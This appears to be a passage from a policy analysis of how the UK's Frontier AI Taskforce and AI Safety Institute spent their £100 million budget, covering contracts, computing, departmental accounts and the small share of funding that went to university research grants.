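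The true total is probably higher. DSIT did not initially have to put its smaller contracts on Find a Tender. DSIT's *Automated benchmarking and red line knowledge identification (Chem)* (2024) explains that Signature Science's contract appeared there only after an extension took it over the threshold. A search by buyer can also miss contracts because some are listed under BEIS. The procurement data site Stotles lists Prolific's and Ginkgo's contracts that way, and the page *Gryphon Scientific* on the data site Consolidate does the same for Gryphon's first contract.

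These are also contract values, not payments. DSIT's monthly lists of payments over £25,000 are the place to check what it actually paid.

Officials used the same regulation, and almost the same sentence, to justify eight of the 13 contracts, worth £2.4 million in all. For three of them, they said that only the chosen supplier could provide what the Institute needed. Those suppliers were FutureHouse, Ginkgo and Gryphon, which all worked on AI and biology. All three claims could be true, because testing general knowledge of biology takes different skills from testing a model with laboratory software. But the descriptions are too brief to show that officials had considered other suppliers for each job.

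Direct awards were arguably reasonable at this stage. The Taskforce had less than five months between Hogarth's appointment and the summit, and a competition could have taken much of that time. Few organisations had tested frontier models. The Institute may also have wanted to limit how many bidders saw its plans on sensitive subjects such as biological weapons. Time pressure is a weaker justification for the January 2024 contracts, because by then the summit was over and DSIT had announced that the Institute would be permanent.

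When DSIT later held a competition for similar work, a supplier linked to a university won it. BidStats' *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) records an award of about £210,000 in August 2024 to Imperial College Projects, a company connected to Imperial College London. According to DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies*, the project was a randomised trial in which people with different levels of expertise would carry out a biology task in a laboratory. The award shows that a university could take on this kind of work as a contractor, but it is only one contract, and the study required a laboratory, which universities have and most AI testing companies do not.

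### Who paid for the computing

Testing a model does not always require much computing power. If the developer runs the model on its own machines, a tester can send it questions over the internet and study the answers. In June 2023 several leading AI companies had promised the government early and deeper access to their models, which would have allowed such tests.

Some kinds of research usually require a copy of the model and advanced chips to run it on. For example, researchers may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new data, to find out whether someone could remove its safeguards. In interpretability research, they examine the calculations inside a model to work out how it reaches its answers. Hogarth argued that researchers in universities and government had far less computing power than those in industry, and called this the "compute divide".

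The Taskforce got its first computing power with help from No 10 Data Science, the data team in the prime minister's office. Hogarth said in September that the two were working together so that his researchers could start fine-tuning and interpretability work straight away. He did not say how many chips they had or what they cost. The Cabinet Office may have paid, since its budget covers the prime minister's office, but DSIT could equally have reimbursed it or bought the capacity directly from a cloud company with No 10's advice. No published figure shows who paid.

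Isambard-AI, the University of Bristol's supercomputer, is the most obvious way a large part of the £100 million could have reached a university. Hogarth wrote in October that the Taskforce had "supported" DSIT and the university in launching it. That could mean money, but it more likely means advice and staff time, because he gave no sum, and a contribution of several million pounds to one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers would have been worth announcing.

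The machine also had separate funding. It was the first part of the AIRR, which ministers had announced in the 2023 Budget and which received its money through UKRI. The government had described the Taskforce's £100 million as additional to the Budget's computing money. There is no sign that it later moved any of the Taskforce's budget to Bristol, to the AIRR's other machine at Cambridge, or to the planned exascale system at Edinburgh. The £100 million therefore probably did not pay for any university's supercomputer, although DSIT could have made a small transfer within its own budget without announcing it.

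If anything, universities would be supporting the government's own research. DSIT promised the Institute priority access to the AIRR, whose machines were hosted by universities and paid for from another budget. DSIT did not say how many hours the Institute would get, or whether it would pay for them.

If the Institute used a tenth of Isambard-AI's roughly 5,000 chips for a full year, it would use about 4.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed commercial price of £2 an hour, that access would be worth £8.8 million, nearly three times the value of the 13 contracts. None of it would have to appear as spending by the Institute, but academics would lose the use of those chips for the year.

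At the end of October 2023, Hogarth described Isambard-AI as not yet built, so the Institute must have relied mainly on computing from elsewhere for its first months of evaluations that winter. DSIT did not say where that computing came from or which budget paid for it.

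## What the accounts show, and what reached universities

On 13 December 2023 Michelle Donelan told MPs that Britain had invested more money in AI safety than any other country, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). By that date the Taskforce's known contracts and its researchers' estimated pay came to less than £2 million. Donelan was counting money the government had set aside, some of it for a financial year that had not yet begun.

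### Which years the £100 million covered

The Taskforce existed for just over six months. Donelan told Baroness Stowell in a letter of 2 November 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, that it was becoming the Institute. DSIT published its policy paper on the Institute the same day, and the change took effect immediately.

That was 192 days after ministers announced the £100 million. Spending it all in that time would have taken more than £520,000 a day, including the eight weeks before Ian Hogarth became chair. The Taskforce's four known contracts and its researchers' estimated pay come to about £1.5 million for the whole period. Only a very large purchase, most likely of computing power, could have made up the difference, and there is no sign of one.

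In the policy paper, DSIT promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, which is the best evidence that the money was meant to last longer. But DSIT's own spending plans ran only to March 2025. In its Main Estimate memorandum, which explains the budget it asked Parliament to approve for 2024–25, DSIT (2024) wrote that its funding was still based on the 2021 spending review, which set budgets only up to that date.

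The £100 million most likely covered two financial years, 2023–24 and 2024–25. DSIT did not say how it divided the money between them, which makes the promise of annual funding hard to value. The promise was worth £250 million over the five years to March 2030 if ministers had planned £50 million for each year, or £400 million if they had planned £20 million for the first year and £80 million for the second. DSIT also made the promise conditional on the Institute showing that it still needed that much public money.

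The Taskforce therefore almost certainly did not spend £100 million. The government announced that sum for the Taskforce, which spent a small part of it before the Institute took over. The Institute may not have inherited all the rest. DSIT did not say whether its own policy teams kept any of the money for the work on public services and British AI capability.

### The Institute in DSIT's budgets

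DSIT listed changes to the Institute's funding under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media sectors", so at least some of the money was in that part of its budget. The heading also covered cyber security and digital infrastructure. Someone looking for AI safety research under "Science and Research" could easily miss it.

Some of the money came from other departments. In its Main Estimate memorandum, DSIT recorded transfers from them to support the announcement of 24 April 2023, but it did not name the departments or give a total. It did say that several departments' contributions to the Institute were £6.5 million higher in 2024–25 than in the final budget for 2023–24.

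The £6.5 million is the increase in the departments' contributions from the first year to the second, and it doesn't show the total for either year. Contributions could have risen from £2 million to £8.5 million, or from £30 million to £36.5 million. The increase suggests that the money was weighted towards the second year, when the Institute would have had more staff to spend it.

DSIT counted the contributions as capital spending. In government budgets, capital covers research and development as well as buildings and machines, so the Institute could have used capital money to evaluate a model's knowledge of biology without buying any equipment.

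Departments can revise their budgets late in the year through a Supplementary Estimate. In its memorandum on the 2024–25 revision, DSIT (2025) described two "switches" involving the Institute. A switch moves money between categories without adding any, so the amounts switched should not be added to the £100 million or to each other.

The larger switch moved £16.2 million from programmes to administration. In its memorandum, DSIT first described this as a long-running agreement to reallocate the budgets of the National Cyber Security Programme and the Institute, but elsewhere attributed a switch of the same amount to the cyber programme alone. The Institute's share could have been most of the £16.2 million or very little of it.

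In the other switch, which was for the Institute alone, DSIT moved £4.9 million from administration to capital to correct how it had classified the costs. This may have been researchers' pay. At the estimated cost of £107,000 to £171,000 per researcher, £4.9 million would have paid for 29 to 46 researchers for a year. The Institute had just over 30 in May 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, so the sum is about the right size. This explanation would also fit the claim in the policy paper reposted by the Republic of Agora that the Institute had classified technical jobs as research and development. But DSIT did not say what the £4.9 million was for, and officials could have been reclassifying contracts instead.

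None of these figures is a total for the Institute, and all of them are budgets.

### What DSIT spent in 2023–24

DSIT and its agencies spent £13.1 billion in 2023–24, including £9.6 billion by UKRI, according to DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024). Even if the Taskforce and the Institute had spent the full £100 million that year, it would have been less than 1% of the total.

The core department spent £226.7 million under the digital, broadcasting and media heading. This probably included the Taskforce's spending, but the heading is too broad to tell how much the Taskforce spent. The full £100 million would have been 44% of that total.

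DSIT spent £297.5 million less than the final limits on its planned spending. In its financial review, it attributed £279.5 million of this to five causes, including the Met Office's supercomputer, a telecoms programme and a guarantee scheme for researchers who applied to the EU's Horizon Europe programme. The Taskforce and the Institute were not among the five, and the remaining £18 million was left unexplained.

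If the Taskforce had finished the year £50 million under its final budget, it should have been on the list, because the list included the guarantee scheme, which had a smaller underspend of £47.4 million. A £50 million underspend would also have been larger than the unexplained £18 million, unless overspending elsewhere had offset part of it. A large underspend against the final budget is therefore unlikely.

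The final budget may have been much smaller than the original, however. Parliament published DSIT's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology Supplementary Estimates Memoranda 2023-24* (2024) on 6 March 2024, 25 days before the financial year ended. By then officials would have known roughly how much the Institute could still spend. They could have cut its budget to match and used the rest elsewhere, or asked to spend it the following year. DSIT made changes on that scale. Its memorandum for the following year shows that its capital budget for 2023–24 fell by £473.5 million between the Main and Supplementary Estimates.

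For example, suppose officials budgeted £40 million for the first year, saw by January that they would spend only £12 million, and cut the budget to that amount. The accounts would then show no underspend. To tell whether the Taskforce spent its money as quickly as ministers intended, a reader would need both the original budget and the outturn, and DSIT gave neither in its financial review.

DSIT's final budget for 2024–25, the second year, was £14.3 billion in day-to-day and capital spending within its Treasury limits. This covers the whole department, so it does not show how much the Institute spent. There is no known figure for what the Taskforce or the Institute actually spent in either year.

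### The cost of the AI Safety Summit

The summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 cost DSIT £27.7 million in 2023–24, according to the department's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. DSIT answered in 18 days with a single sum, so it could evidently add up the cost of one AI project across its budgets. It did not say which budget the money came from.

The £100 million did not necessarily pay for the summit, although the Taskforce prepared demonstrations for it and Faculty's contract ended the day after it closed. The summit cost nearly nine times as much as the 13 known research contracts combined, so if the fund did pay for it, that would explain much of the missing detail.

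Ministers announced the £100 million for a taskforce weeks before they announced a summit. In the policy paper, DSIT also described launching the Taskforce and hosting the summit as separate achievements. Without evidence connecting the two budgets, the summit's £27.7 million cost is best treated as additional to the £100 million.

Some of the money DSIT paid to Faculty or Trail of Bits could still be in both the £27.7 million and the contract total, if DSIT counted the demonstrations as part of the summit. The overlap would be at most about £1.1 million, the value of the Taskforce's four contracts.

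### Where the £100 million could have gone

The table covers the two financial years to March 2025. Its estimate of researchers' pay extends the earlier one by a year, on the assumption that the Institute employed the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers throughout 2024–25.

| Item | Known | Estimated | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pay | No published figure | £4.3 million to £12 million | Advertised salaries, pensions and National Insurance |
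| Research contracts | £3.4 million contracted | | 13 contracts to January 2024, plus one with Imperial College Projects in August 2024 |
| Computing | No published figure | No reliable estimate | Some capacity arranged with No 10's help; the AIRR had its own budget |
| Other DSIT functions | No published figure | No reliable estimate | Work on public services and British AI capability that stayed in DSIT |
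| Unexplained remainder | | £85 million to £92 million | £100 million minus the first two rows |

The remainder has no public explanation, but there is no evidence that any of it is missing. Some of it must have paid for civil servants, offices, travel and the many contracts that the Institute signed after January 2024. DSIT may also have spent some on other work or returned some to the Treasury. If the £100 million also paid for the summit, the remainder would be between £57 million and £65 million.

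Staff costs in the first year could not have used up most of the £100 million. The upper estimate for all of DSIT's dedicated AI teams is £20.5 million, and adding the 13 contracts brings the total to less than £24 million.

Computing could have taken a much larger share. At the assumed price of £2 per chip per hour, £40 million would rent about 2,300 advanced chips for a year, nearly half as many as in Isambard-AI. That would be a lot for a team of 30 to 60 researchers, but Hogarth aimed to match the resources of researchers at the leading AI companies.

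The money is less likely to have paid for the AIRR itself. Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2023 that the AIRR "has already been funded". However, in its Main Estimate memorandum, DSIT listed support for the AIRR at Bristol among the commitments that it had absorbed within its existing budget for 2024–25. In principle, officials could have found that money by cutting the Institute's budget.

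DSIT probably had no need to take money from the Institute to pay for a supercomputer, because it had more capital budget than it needed. By the end of the year, the AIRR was one of several programmes that required less money than DSIT had expected, according to the Supplementary Estimate memorandum, and the department gave up £539 million of its capital budget as a result. Three of the other programmes accounted for £363 million of this, which leaves as much as £176 million for the AIRR and anything else that DSIT did not itemise.

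DSIT may also have spent less on AI in public services than it first planned. By December 2023 the Cabinet Office and No 10 were setting up their own unit for this work, the Incubator for AI. Donelan told the committee that DSIT would support the unit with its expertise, but she did not mention money.

### The money that reached universities

The table includes payments from other budgets, because these are the ones most easily mistaken for Taskforce money.

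| Route | Institution | Sum | Date | Paying budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | None identified before the Institute's own grants programme | | | |
| Contract | Imperial College Projects, a company connected to Imperial College London | About £210,000 contracted | August 2024 | DSIT; possibly the £100 million |
| Secondment | Oxford and Cambridge | No published payment; estimated at £0 to £360,000 | September 2023 to March 2025 | Not disclosed |
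| Capital | Bristol and Cambridge | £300 million announced for the AIRR as a whole | November 2023 | AIRR, through UKRI |
| Computing time | None by December 2023 | | | AIRR |

None of the 13 contracts that the Taskforce and the Institute awarded by the end of January 2024 went to a university. The only known contract with a university's company is for the biology trial at Imperial. The Institute awarded it in the second of the two years that the £100 million probably covered, so the £100 million may have funded it, but no source names the budget. Anyone who counts the Alan Turing Institute as part of the university sector could add £160,750 for its trading company, Turing Innovations.

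**Secondments.** The top of the range assumes that DSIT reimbursed Oxford for all of Yarin Gal's working time until March 2025, and Cambridge for all of David Krueger's during his six months, both at the top researcher's cost. The actual sum was probably far lower and could have been zero.

**Capital** is by far the largest sum in the table but the least relevant to the £100 million, because it came from the AIRR's separate budget.

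**Computing time.** University researchers could not have used the Bristol machine while the Taskforce existed. Donelan told the committee that it would come into service in the summer of 2024, and the one at Cambridge within a few weeks. When Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked whether the AIRR was for academic research or for small commercial developers, she replied that the department was still working out the details.

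The lack of a known grant is weaker evidence than it appears, because Find a Tender and Contracts Finder list purchases and would not normally include a grant of any size. DSIT could also have paid universities through UKRI. In its Supplementary Estimate memorandum for 2024–25, DSIT raised UKRI's budget by £219.6 million, partly to cover programmes that UKRI runs on the department's behalf. That sum could include a few million pounds for AI safety research without anyone outside government noticing.

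Ministers' own descriptions are better evidence that the Taskforce did not award any grants. Donelan wanted to show MPs how much the government was doing on AI safety, and a grant to a British university would have been a good example. When she described the Institute's research function to the committee, she spoke of keeping up with the risks and did not mention grants. In the policy paper, DSIT wrote that the Institute would form partnerships with leading academics and "conduct and support" research which others had neglected. Supporting research could include paying for it, but DSIT did not announce a grants programme there. It first announced one in May 2024, with a first phase worth £4 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

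Judging by what ministers chose to publicise, the Taskforce probably made no research grants to universities, though a single small award could disprove this.

Universities were receiving much larger sums for AI from elsewhere in government. Feryal Clark (2024), a DSIT minister, told Parliament in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence: Research* that UKRI had allocated more than £1 billion to AI research, including doctoral training, the Alan Turing Institute and the research programme Responsible AI UK. She listed the AI Safety Institute's grants separately, which suggests they were not part of the £1 billion. A university department could therefore have received millions of pounds for AI in 2023 without getting anything from the Taskforce.

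No payment to a university is known to have come from the £100 million, so the lowest estimate of universities' share is zero. If the Imperial contract was paid from it, their share would be about £210,000, or 0.2%. Adding the highest estimate for secondments and the whole first phase of the grants programme would bring it to about £4.6 million. That is a high estimate, because some of the grants could have gone to other organisations or fallen due after March 2025.

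The true amount could still be higher, because at least £85 million has no public explanation and universities could have received some of that too.

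## Explanations for the small share of university grants

Hogarth did not explain the lack of university grants in his first two progress reports or in his evidence to the Lords, and DSIT did not explain it in its policy paper on the Institute. They explained why the government needed its own researchers, why they had to move quickly, and why some tests had to stay in official hands. They gave these as reasons for what the Taskforce did, so using them to explain the lack of grants requires inference. Another explanation, that DSIT left grants to UKRI because grants were UKRI's job, is entirely an inference.

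### Expertise inside government

Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 that the Taskforce's "core objective is state capacity". University grants would have added little to that capacity, because research on a grant may take years, and a minister who has to respond to a new model needs someone in government who can test it that week.

But Hogarth's own example of state capacity included universities. He compared AI with fertility treatment, which Britain regulated after a report by the philosopher Mary Warnock. He said the country had managed fertility treatment because the public sector understood it, and he counted the "huge amount of capability within academia" as part of that understanding. In AI, he said, brilliant academics such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had left to build companies. One response was to hire researchers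 into government, but the government could also have paid for more of them to stay in universities and called on them there, as it had over fertility treatment.

Hogarth did not have to choose between salaries and grants, because his researchers' pay took up so little of the £100 million. Building a team in Whitehall was a good reason to hire first, but it does little to justify leaving university groups out of the work that went to outsiders.

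### The summit deadline

Hogarth had 136 days between his appointment on 18 June and the opening of the AI Safety Summit on 1 November. The time pressure continued after the summit. In December, Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the next set of models would arrive within six months, although she was explaining why she had no plans for an AI bill.

A grant competition is slow because outside experts have to judge the proposals. *What happens after you submit your proposal*, published by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI, describes the steps for applications through an older online system. EPSRC staff check that the applicant is eligible and send the proposal to at least four reviewers, who have three weeks to respond. The applicant then has ten working days to correct factual errors. After that, a panel ranks the proposals,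 and a decision normally follows within two weeks.

Those three waits total only seven weeks, but reviewers are often late or unavailable, particularly in the holidays, and EPSRC then has to find others. EPSRC aims to decide at least 80% of proposals within 20 weeks and tells applicants to expect an answer within 26. Across UKRI, Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) gives median times for 2025–26 of 127 days for targeted calls and 195 days for projects that researchers propose themselves. Wonkhe's *UKRI's new strategy* describes these as waits from application to decision and implies that they had been getting longer, so UKRI may have been quicker in 2023.

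None of those figures includes the time researchers need to write a proposal. Two AI competitions from the same period give a fuller timetable:

- In UKRI's *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, the funder offered one award of up to £25 million for a team to lead a national research programme. The University of Cambridge's *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2022) listed the competition on 1 December 2022, with a closing date of 11 January and a start date of 1 May 2023.
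- UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects* offered up to £10 million for three to five projects. According to RAI UK's *Keystone Projects* (2023), the call came out on 30 November 2023, full proposals were due on 16 February, and projects were to start on 1 May 2024.

The table shows when each process would have finished if it had begun on the day the government appointed Hogarth.

| Process | Length | Finish if begun on 18 June 2023 |
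|---|---|---|
| UKRI targeted call, application to decision (median, 2025–26) | 127 days | 23 October |
| EPSRC's target for 80% of proposals, submission to decision | 140 days | 5 November |
| Responsible and trustworthy AI, listing to planned start | 151 days | 16 November |
| Keystone projects, call to planned start | 153 days | 18 November |
| EPSRC's normal limit, submission to decision | 182 days | 17 December |
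| UKRI project proposed by researchers, application to decision (median, 2025–26) | 195 days | 30 December |

Even the fastest of these would have left nine days for research before the summit, so an ordinary grant competition could not have produced results in time.

UKRI can award grants faster. EPSRC, for example, may fund a small proposal with excellent reviews without sending it to a panel. Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s three-day research grant call ‘unfair on applicants’* describes a call that effectively gave institutions three days to bid for up to £1.5 million, although applicants had known for weeks that it was coming. A former head of strategy at UKRI, by then at the University of Bath, objected that such calls harmed quality as well as equality and put heavy demands on an already strained system.

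The deadline is a weaker explanation for the months after the summit. The £100 million probably had to last until March 2025. If DSIT had opened a competition on 7 September 2023, when Hogarth published his first progress report, and kept to the keystone timetable, projects would have started in early February 2024, more than a year before that period ended. UKRI launched the keystone call just four weeks after the summit.

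The deadline does not explain the lack of quick contracts with university groups. DSIT could have bought a small study from a university laboratory as quickly as it hired Trail of Bits, and the study would not have needed an unusual amount of money. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) puts the average competitive UKRI grant at £0.5 million in 2022–23, almost exactly the value of DSIT's contract with Faculty.

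University groups may have been harder to hire at short notice, because a professor with a new project often has to recruit a researcher first, while a consultancy can move staff over from another client. This explanation is a guess, and it would not apply to a group that already had people working on AI safety.

### Model access and secret knowledge

In its policy paper of November 2023, DSIT wrote that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these required "access to very sensitive knowledge". In her letter to Baroness Stowell the same day, Donelan added that such tests could have legal ramifications for private actors, but she did not specify which. She may have been thinking of a researcher who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon and then has to store the answer.

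Access to the models was another obstacle. The leading companies had promised the Taskforce access, but a university group with a grant would still have needed a company's permission to test an unreleased model.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, gave the Lords some evidence that secrecy kept academics at a distance. He had chaired a group for DSIT that fed ideas to the Taskforce. The group had interesting ideas about public services, such as working with the call centres that handle people's dealings with government, but none about defence. Lawrence said defence ideas were very difficult to get hold of because of the nature of that community.

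DSIT hired private companies for its work on biology and cybersecurity despite the secrecy. Either parts of the work did not need secret knowledge or DSIT found a way to share that knowledge, so a university could probably have done some of the work. Jean Innes, the incoming chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, told the same hearing that her institute was MI5's first public partner.

Much safety research required neither secrets nor a company's permission. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a British company that releases open models, told the Lords that an open model released the previous week with funding from Abu Dhabi rivalled GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. His own company had fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, within days. University researchers could have used such models to study, for example, how easily someone could remove a model's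 safeguards. The results might not have applied to GPT-4, which was more capable and closed, but they would have been useful to a government worried about misuse.

DSIT's list of possible research for the Institute included techniques for finding bias in training data and better ways to measure AI's effects on society, neither of which seems to require secrecy.

### UKRI as the existing grant-maker

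To award grants itself, the Taskforce would have had to build a grants office from scratch, when UKRI already ran one of the largest in the country. UKRI made decisions on 28,866 applications in 2023–24, according to the National Audit Office.

DSIT did not say this was why the Taskforce gave no grants, but its plans for the Institute are consistent with that explanation. DSIT said the Institute's evaluations of AI's effects on society would build on existing programmes, including Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), which ran the keystone call.

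Lawrence, the university researcher on the Lords panel, compared the Taskforce's £100 million "over five years" with a UKRI budget of about £7 billion a year. DSIT's papers point to two years rather than his five, but over either period the Taskforce's annual funding was less than 1% of UKRI's. He was "a little nervous about all this attention on quite a small investment", and had been confused that ministers could announce a safety summit while a £30 million responsible AI hub got so little notice. He wanted the government to make better use of the research it was already funding, and did not ask for a share of the Taskforce's money.

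Relying on UKRI is a problem because its AI programmes were not designed for the Taskforce's subject. The keystone call listed AI safety, security and misuse among the open questions, but it also noted that the government had recently highlighted longer-term safety and that short- to medium-term risks remained unresolved. Applicants had to combine technical and non-technical disciplines, and UKRI expected them to ask for between £2 million and £3.5 million. These terms would have effectively excluded a small computer science group that wanted £300,000 to test safeguards.

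Lawrence said that in the early days of machine learning, researchers found it very difficult to get money from EPSRC, which worked "very well for established communities". European funding had kept him in academia. Research on the safety of frontier models was at a similarly early stage in 2023, so it might have been short of money if left to the usual funding channels.

DSIT could also have paid UKRI to run a competition on its behalf. In its call for the responsible and trustworthy AI award, UKRI described the award as a route for additional funding and asked applicants to plan for "mini competitions" that would bring in other researchers. DSIT could have proposed adding a few million pounds to the award for frontier AI safety, subject to UKRI's approval.

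DSIT would have had to give up some control to fund the work through UKRI. Under the Haldane principle, which Lawrence mentioned, ministers leave the choice of individual research projects to experts. DSIT could have asked UKRI to fund work on AI and biological weapons, but it could not properly have told UKRI which laboratory to fund. If Hogarth wanted to choose both the test and who ran it, a contract suited him better.

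### The lead of company laboratories

Innes told the Lords it was "a statement of fact" that most cutting-edge work was happening in industrial laboratories, and that the government therefore could not do what it had always done. She cited the companies' budgets for staff and computing, and the difficulty of getting chips. She was supporting the Taskforce's ambition and had not been asked about grants. But she was about to run an institute that works closely with universities, so she had more to gain from saying the opposite.

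Brooks put the cost of training and developing GPT-4 at about $100 million, which would have taken most of the Taskforce's £100 million budget. A £0.5 million grant would not have let a university build a comparable model.

The Taskforce's 11 partners were mostly small organisations that studied other people's models, which a university group could also have done. Neither they nor the Taskforce were trying to build a frontier model. Lawrence told the Lords that Britain had world-leading people in the field, and named the University of Edinburgh as one place with outstanding groups.

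Hogarth was recruiting from universities, so he plainly agreed that they had some of the right people. If Yarin Gal and David Krueger were good enough to shape the government's research programme, their groups at Oxford and Cambridge were presumably good enough to receive a contract or grant, although DSIT would have had to manage the conflict of interest.

The companies' lead could equally have been an argument for funding universities. Hogarth described a "compute divide" in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, and the government responded with the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which offered academics access to chips but did not pay salaries.

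### Criticism of the Taskforce, and Hogarth's reply

The Lords hearing also produced three criticisms of the Taskforce's approach. None of them was a complaint about the lack of university grants.

Baroness Harding was concerned about the mix of people. She pointed out that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that Warnock had been a philosopher, not a biologist. Later she said Hogarth seemed to be building "a single-discipline task force", and that she struggled to see how AI researchers alone could design guardrails. Universities could have supplied the missing disciplines, but she did not suggest paying them to do so.

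Hogarth asked for patience because he was 11 weeks into the job. He said the board already included a practising GP, Helen Stokes-Lampard, and that connecting AI researchers with national security experts was a first step towards a more diverse group. He had learned from start-ups that "if you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing". The reply was reasonable for September, and by the end of October he had broadened the team a little by recruiting Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI.

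When Harding asked whether the Taskforce was concentrating on risks at the expense of opportunities, Hogarth gave his best-known answer, that this was "a sequencing challenge". He said the Taskforce would deal with national security risks first and build up its other work in parallel. He was not talking about grants, so his answer was not a promise of those the Institute announced in May 2024.

Brooks welcomed the Taskforce and Hogarth's appointment, but he wanted the government to spend more widely. In the time the Taskforce had existed, he said, France had put €40 million into open-source AI and €500 million into wider innovation in language models. He asked for "a sustained commitment to investment" across the field, not just in frontier models from a handful of companies around San Francisco. His company stood to benefit from such a policy. He wanted it to help several groups, including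 researchers, but mainly independent developers and small firms.

Hogarth did not answer him about the spending. When the discussion turned to open models, Hogarth agreed that they helped competition and made AI more transparent, but warned that nobody could withdraw a dangerous one after its release. That is a reason to be careful about funding the release of powerful models, but it has little bearing on whether to fund academics to study models already public.

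Lawrence's criticism was about how organisations absorb outside ideas. He said a company can place its machine learning experts in the teams that have a problem to solve, as Amazon did when he worked there, or gather them in a central group. A central group takes in deep technical expertise much faster but "really struggles to distribute" it to everyone else. The Taskforce was a central group, so he thought its success would depend on choosing projects that mattered to the rest of government and building links to the people who would use the results.

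He was nevertheless "very supportive" of the Taskforce, and had pressed for AI projects with backing from the top of government. Hogarth did not respond to the point at the hearing. Grants to universities would not obviously have solved the problem, because academics are even more removed from services such as government call centres than researchers in Whitehall are.

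## How the AI Safety Institute has funded universities since November 2023

The Institute announced its first research grants in May 2024, six months after it replaced the Taskforce. By February 2026 it had launched three schemes. The largest had more than £27 million available, some of it from AI companies. The total that universities received is not known, but the size and rules of each scheme limit how much it could be.

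### What the Institute inherited

In its November 2023 policy paper, DSIT made the Taskforce's research team the core of the Institute. Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the Institute took over the Taskforce's external advisory board and priority access to the AIRR. DSIT's own policy teams kept the work on public services and British AI capability, so the Institute began with a narrower job than the Taskforce and no known grants to administer.

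DSIT was friendly but vague about universities. It said the Institute would help academics take part in work on advanced AI, which was "too often kept out of reach" of them. It thanked the companies and civil society organisations that had offered to second staff, but mentioned no offers from universities.

DSIT had promised annual funding for the rest of the decade, subject to need, but did not say how much. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute was advertising "£66m in funding per financial year" on its website. If that is the amount DSIT promised to continue, the original £100 million consisted of £34 million for 2023–24 and £66 million for 2024–25.

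This estimate assumes that a change of government and two spending settlements left the sum unchanged. But it fits the other evidence that the £100 million covered two years and was weighted towards the second. On the same assumption, the promise was worth £330 million over the five years to March 2030.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a larger figure for the government money behind the Institute, £360 million, which must cover several years. The original £100 million plus four years at £66 million comes to £364 million, so the newspaper may have counted all the funding from 2023 to March 2029.

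### The Systemic Safety Grants

Michelle Donelan announced up to £8.5 million in grants on the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The money was for "systemic AI safety", which means protecting the institutions and infrastructure that use AI, rather than testing a particular model. A researcher might study how a hospital should prepare for an AI system that fails without warning, or how a bank can protect its customers from deepfakes.

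The Institute first called its systemic safety grants "fast grants". The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024), published on 22 May, invited proposals from UK-based researchers in any field who had a host organisation to receive the money. The host could be a university, a business, a civil society organisation or part of government. Foreign researchers could join a team.

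The Institute opened the first phase in October 2024, after Labour had taken office and Peter Kyle had replaced Donelan. It offered £4 million for about 20 projects, Computer Weekly reported, and kept the rest of the £8.5 million for later phases. Each project could receive up to £200,000. Proposals were due by 26 November, and the Institute planned to choose the winners by the end of January 2025 and award the money in February.

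In the May announcement, the Institute was to run the programme with UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute, but by the October announcement its partners were EPSRC and Innovate UK, both parts of UKRI. These two appear to have helped run the competition rather than pay for it, since Computer Weekly described the £4 million as money the government had committed through the Institute.

The grants were due to be awarded about four months after their launch in October, slightly quicker than in UKRI's two responsible AI competitions of 2022 and 2023. But academics who heard Donelan's announcement in May had to wait about nine months for any money, longer than the Taskforce had existed, which was little more than six months.

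The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 winners from more than 300 applications, a success rate of less than 7%. If every applicant asked for the full £200,000, they requested more than £60 million in total, or 15 times what was available.

Many people outside government wanted to do this kind of research, though it is less clear how many of them could have helped the Taskforce in 2023. A group that understands how hospitals adopt software would be a good candidate for a systemic safety grant, but it might not be able to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

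Universities could have received up to the full £4 million, but probably received less, because businesses and non-profits also applied and Innovate UK mainly funds businesses. The number of university-led projects and the sums they received are not known.

The individual grants were small. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* describes them as seed grants lasting 12 months. A £200,000 grant would pay for one or two researchers for a year, at the costs estimated earlier for the Institute's own staff. The average competitive UKRI grant was two and a half times as large.

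Donelan's department said in May 2024 that the most promising proposals could become longer projects with further funding. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) has an entry on a second phase, which would have had £4.5 million left from the original £8.5 million. No second-phase award is known.

### Whether the £100 million paid for the first grants

The first phase opened in 2024–25, the second of the two years that the £100 million probably covered. But the Institute did not plan to award the grants until February 2025, when the financial year had at most two months left.

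The Institute probably paid for most of the first phase from its 2025–26 budget, although ministers had announced the phase much earlier. If all 20 projects received £200,000, started on 1 February and spent the money evenly over 12 months, they would have spent about £670,000 by 31 March 2025 and the other £3.3 million in the following financial year. A two-month delay would have pushed all of the spending into 2025–26.

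This also lowers the most that universities could have received from the £100 million through the known routes, from £4.6 million to about £1.24 million. The earlier figure included the whole first phase of the grants. The lower one includes only the first two months of the grants (£670,000), the Imperial contract (£210,000) and the highest estimate for secondments (£360,000), and it still assumes that universities won every grant.

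### The Challenge Fund

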